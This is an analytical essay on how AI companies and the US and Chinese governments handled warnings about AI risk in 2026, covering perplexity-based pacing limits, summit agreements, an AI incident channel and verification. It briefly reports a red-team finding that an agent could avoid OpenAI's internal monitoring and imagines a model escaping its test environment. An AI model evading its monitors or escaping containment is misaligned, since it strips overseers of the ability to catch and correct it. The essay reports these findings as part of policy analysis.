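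Penalties matter less if the purpose of evaluation is to reassure a rival, because the threat that the rival will resume racing can deter cheating. So far, though, the companies have not agreed to a limit on their pace that an evaluator could report them for exceeding.

Outside inspection has at least exposed weaknesses. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

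*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company could keep every promise of that kind without slowing its AI development.

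### Proposals for a shared limit

Companies that want to hold each other to a pace of AI development need a way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on perplexity limits and wait to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

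Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November by proposing evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that they named no outside body to verify compliance.

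Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), "responding in kind". After months of general agreement about the danger, the two leading rivals were now exchanging capability information that companies normally keep secret.

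Each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can tell from these figures alone which is ahead. But each can see whether the other's progress is speeding up. This may be useful because it makes cheating easier to detect without showing how close the race is. However, Kaplan also published general capability scores, which reveal more about Anthropic's position. The companies also report the figures themselves, so one that wanted to cheat could leave a model out.

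Kaplan doubts that loss would work as a limit by itself. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could get around the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan uses.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much such a limit might slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved at 52% of the speed of the best models overall. If the most advanced private models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov says it is far from certain that the result carries over to private models, especially once companies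 had put all their effort into other kinds of training.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. They also think companies could game it. For instance, a model that never used the letter "Z" would do worse at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

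These objections are about how to design a limit, and all of these writers want some way to slow down. The companies have discussed what to measure but have not agreed on a number, a date or a penalty.

### Did a warning make a rival speed up?

In Ding's model, a warning can make a rival hurry by revealing that the sender is ahead. If Amodei is right about the summer, the companies sped up in the months after Anthropic's April warning. But he attributes this mainly to AI systems helping with research, which could have caused the same acceleration without a warning. Larsen and colleagues see remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures over the past year or so, which suggests that the speedup began before April.

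OpenAI's most visible reactions to danger were to pause training, in the summer and again in September, and to shelve a model. These steps followed its own incident and test results, so they do not show how it responded to Anthropic's warnings. A company that sped up because of a rival's warning would have little reason to admit it. To detect this, outsiders would need to compare internal plans from before and after 7 April, such as release dates or the computing power devoted to cybersecurity.

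A company can also provoke its rivals by staying ahead while warning them. Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's success leads other companies to copy its safety practices. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's rivals then race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. He thinks the safety gains are not worth that race, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from good enough.

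### Telling the government first

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before announcing the discovery on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

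Publishing the evidence would have helped attackers, but governments could vouch for it instead. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after the Americans briefed it, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Defenders could therefore start replacing vulnerable systems without knowing how the attack worked.

The arrangement resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model, except that every AI developer could read the joint statement and learn that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Because Anthropic and OpenAI had each made a discovery, announcing it gave neither much of an advantage over the other. Other developers may have learned more from the statement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), warns against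 assuming that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research.

The US National Security Agency had reportedly asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography and to limit further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause, but said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

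## How the United States and China have responded to warnings

The executives who warned one another in 2026 also warned governments. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. Both the United States and China have permanent seats on the council. The next evening, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg attended the White House dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. But ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) notes that AI executives also give competition with Chinese firms as a key reason for moving quickly. The same people were telling governments that the technology was dangerous and that the rival might get it first.

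### What each government says about the danger

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, calls for American dominance in AI, but also for agencies to test the most advanced models for national-security risks. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development.

Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that, after meeting Xi in Washington later that month, Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that Trump did not want the United States to lose its lead because of new guardrails.

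The two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" by the time they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, though they had not gone into what the word meant.

So Trump had become more willing to talk about guardrails. It is harder to tell whether he had become more worried, because he did not say in any of these remarks how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. His administration's priorities had not obviously changed. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions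 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Chinese official texts are more explicit about the worst case. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, lists the possibility that AI will one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. At the September summit, Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. He repeated the point in November and called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

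The governments disagree about who should manage the danger. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China wants the United Nations at the centre (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

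The United States and China also complain about each other's conduct. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on the output of someone else's model. In November, the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When asked about the agreement, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed circles in AI, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

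Both governments now say publicly that humans must stay in control of AI. These statements could reduce each side's doubt about whether the other is worried at all. But either government could make them without being worried, and a Chinese official might notice that US officials talk about human control and about winning the AI race in the same week.

### What three summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026.

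| Meeting | What they agreed about AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To start new talks on AI safety | Almost everything |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and who answers the call |
| Shenzhen, November | By the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side would do this or check that the other had |

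The United States and China signed nothing on AI at the Beijing meeting (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). A near miss may have prompted the push for something more specific. According to a CNN report of 18 September, retold by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that spring, during the war with Iran, to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report said that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was baseless.

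Two days after CNN published the story, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held eight hours of talks in New York, and within a week the two countries had agreed to set up the incident channel. The timing suggests a connection, but neither government has linked the events. The Pentagon declined to comment on the story, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The near miss also cannot explain why the two sides wanted to talk about AI, since they had agreed to do so in May, months before the near miss became public.

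Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the September agreement on AI in three sentences. The countries would establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same terms but called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "Super Intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but an agreement creates common knowledge only if both sides have agreed to the same thing.

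Trade negotiators were in charge of the first dialogue on AI between the United States and China. China's Commerce Ministry said it took place during the September trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). In October, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry suggested asking the department responsible (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

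Bessent had said in a speech on the 10th that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to use the November round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command.

After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua reported Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported an exchange of testing methods. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

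The understanding has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader because it covers every major military operation. But it limits how the two countries use AI, not how fast they develop it, so either could have a human approve every strike and still train new models as fast as possible.

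Meanwhile, competition over AI capability intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

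CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports a more favourable view of the September summit from analysts, who saw no breakthrough but thought the working groups it created could stop disputes from escalating. The dialogue is very new, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel could do

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It gave them a quick way to clear up misunderstandings, but both countries kept building missiles.

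The AI channel is also about accidents. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. As of mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Huxiu describes a dispute over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and says China is unwilling to let one side set the threshold alone. It is unclear whether the United States would have reported the episode with the cargo ship, which ended before anyone boarded.

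A working channel would make a race safer, but it could in principle also slightly weaken the case for restraint. Suppose the two states in the worked example put the risk from racing at 42%, including 5 percentage points from the danger that an AI error starts a war. At 42%, neither would want to race against a rival that held back. If a hotline removed those 5 points, the risk would fall to 37%, just below the 40% threshold, and each would want to race even if its rival held back. If both states were going to race anyway, the hotline would raise their expected payoffs from 2.9 to 3.15 each. Given how both governments behaved in 2026, this second case seems closer to reality.

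Alerts could also serve as hazard information. A Chinese official who learned that an American model had escaped its test environment might think that Chinese models could do the same. But an alert could also reveal the sender's progress, as in Ding's model. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials favour the talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to say little. Testing methods are easier to share than results, because a good test can help a rival without revealing how the sender's own models performed.

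### Does the race rest on a mistake?

Some scholars think better information about the rival would do more than any warning. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if there is no race. They said such talk discourages the slow, inclusive discussion that a powerful technology needs, casts other countries as enemies, and can start an actual race.

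In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was trying to reach superintelligence first to gain a decisive advantage, although China certainly competes with the United States in AI. Chinese policy focused more on using AI throughout the economy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description, since its headline target is more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027.

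If this is right, many Americans are racing out of fear of an opponent that is competing for something else. The argument would fail if China has a large, centrally directed project to build superintelligence, or if its leaders start moving scarce chips from commercial uses to such a project. It may also be out of date, because AI advanced enormously between 2025 and late 2026 and Chinese aims may have changed with it. Trump's remark that Xi shares a strong interest in superintelligence could mean that Xi is worried about it or that he has ambitions to build it.

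In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and argue that this makes a race self-defeating, so their case does not depend on China being uninterested. *Against racing to AGI* raises the same concern as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, that a country can bring about the race it fears. Evidence against Katzke and Futerman would differ from evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh. It might show that one side could win safely, perhaps because advanced systems had proved easy to control, or that a rival would accept defeat without resorting to force.

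Others think the rivalry is real and that a lead protects safety or democracy. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 takes this position, and Amodei's essays on pacing share the worry about authoritarian states. On this view, a country that is well ahead is better placed to set terms and has room to slow down when its models become dangerous, which it would not have if it were level with its rival. And if an unaccountable government wins the race, the result could be very bad even if the AI works as intended.

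Formal models give this view some support. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. But the benefit depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety, and there is little evidence of that so far. The companies' voluntary delays in 2026 lasted only weeks.

The American lead must also be real if it is to leave time for safety work. People who want to protect it and people who doubt that it is worth much can both cite figures in support. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model scored 1,503 on a ranking based on users' preferences and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. A gap of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model about 55% of the time, and a lead that small would not leave much time. However, such rankings measure what users like in public models, and American companies have stronger models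 that they have not released. Bessent thought that China was probably many years behind in chips.

If Chinese companies keep up partly by distilling American models, as the American agencies allege, then faster American progress speeds them up, and an American slowdown would slow them too. This weakens the claim that pacing would give China the lead, at least until Chinese companies had caught up. Distillation would also show that they are trying to catch up, as the other camp has said all along.

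Another warning about the technology would not settle this dispute, because Amodei and Ó hÉigeartaigh could agree on the chance of losing control of AI and still disagree about what China wants and what an American lead would achieve. Actions that slow the rival can also make both sides' beliefs harder to change. Supporters see chip controls as a way to gain time, but Chinese officials may see them as proof that the United States means to win. A Chinese official who was ready to hold back would then have less reason to expect the Americans to do the same.

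### What a warning cannot prove

If the dialogue succeeded so well that both governments put the danger at 50%, and each knew that the other did, they would have a reason to stop together. But neither would have proof that the other had stopped. A government may be telling the truth when it says it is frightened, yet it may change its mind a year later or lose control of a ministry that never agreed.

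Suppose, in the worked example, that *p* is 0.5 and a state holding back might detect a racing rival early enough to resume racing and catch up. If it does, its payoff is 2.5 instead of 1, so early proof that a rival is racing reduces the loss from misplaced trust.

| Chance of catching a racing rival in time | Confidence needed to hold back at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 80% | 23% |
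| 90% | 13% |

Here, monitoring that works half the time helps as much as a warning that raises both sides' estimate of the danger from 50% to 57%.

Monitoring can also restrain a state that warnings have not persuaded. At *p* = 0.2, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 8 if it goes undetected and 4 if the rival detects it and races too. It gets 6 by holding back, so racing is the worse choice once the chance of detection exceeds 50%. Even a state that saw no danger would hold back if that chance exceeded 80%, provided its rival also held back.

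These figures depend on detecting cheating in time. If a lead of a few months were permanent, as Aschenbrenner believes, a state could catch its rival cheating and still lose the race. Fudenberg and Koh's result on monitoring lags also requires fast detection. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long cheating can last without inspections.

Governments can see large data centres from satellites and estimate their size from their power supply. They can also follow many of the most advanced chips from the factory, because few companies can make them, and Washington knows how many it has licensed for sale to China. But smuggled chips do not appear in licence records, China is building its own, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which is why the restrictions on overseas data centres exist. A count of chips on Chinese soil would therefore miss some of what Chinese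 developers use. It is even harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a partial solution in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, and inspectors would later compare the snapshots with the developer's own record. Both governments would have to accept special chips and foreign inspectors, and neither the September text nor Bessent's account of November mentions inspections. The proposal would also miss progress that needs little hardware, so a state could respect every limit on chips and still pull ahead because its researchers, or their AI systems, had found a better way to train models.
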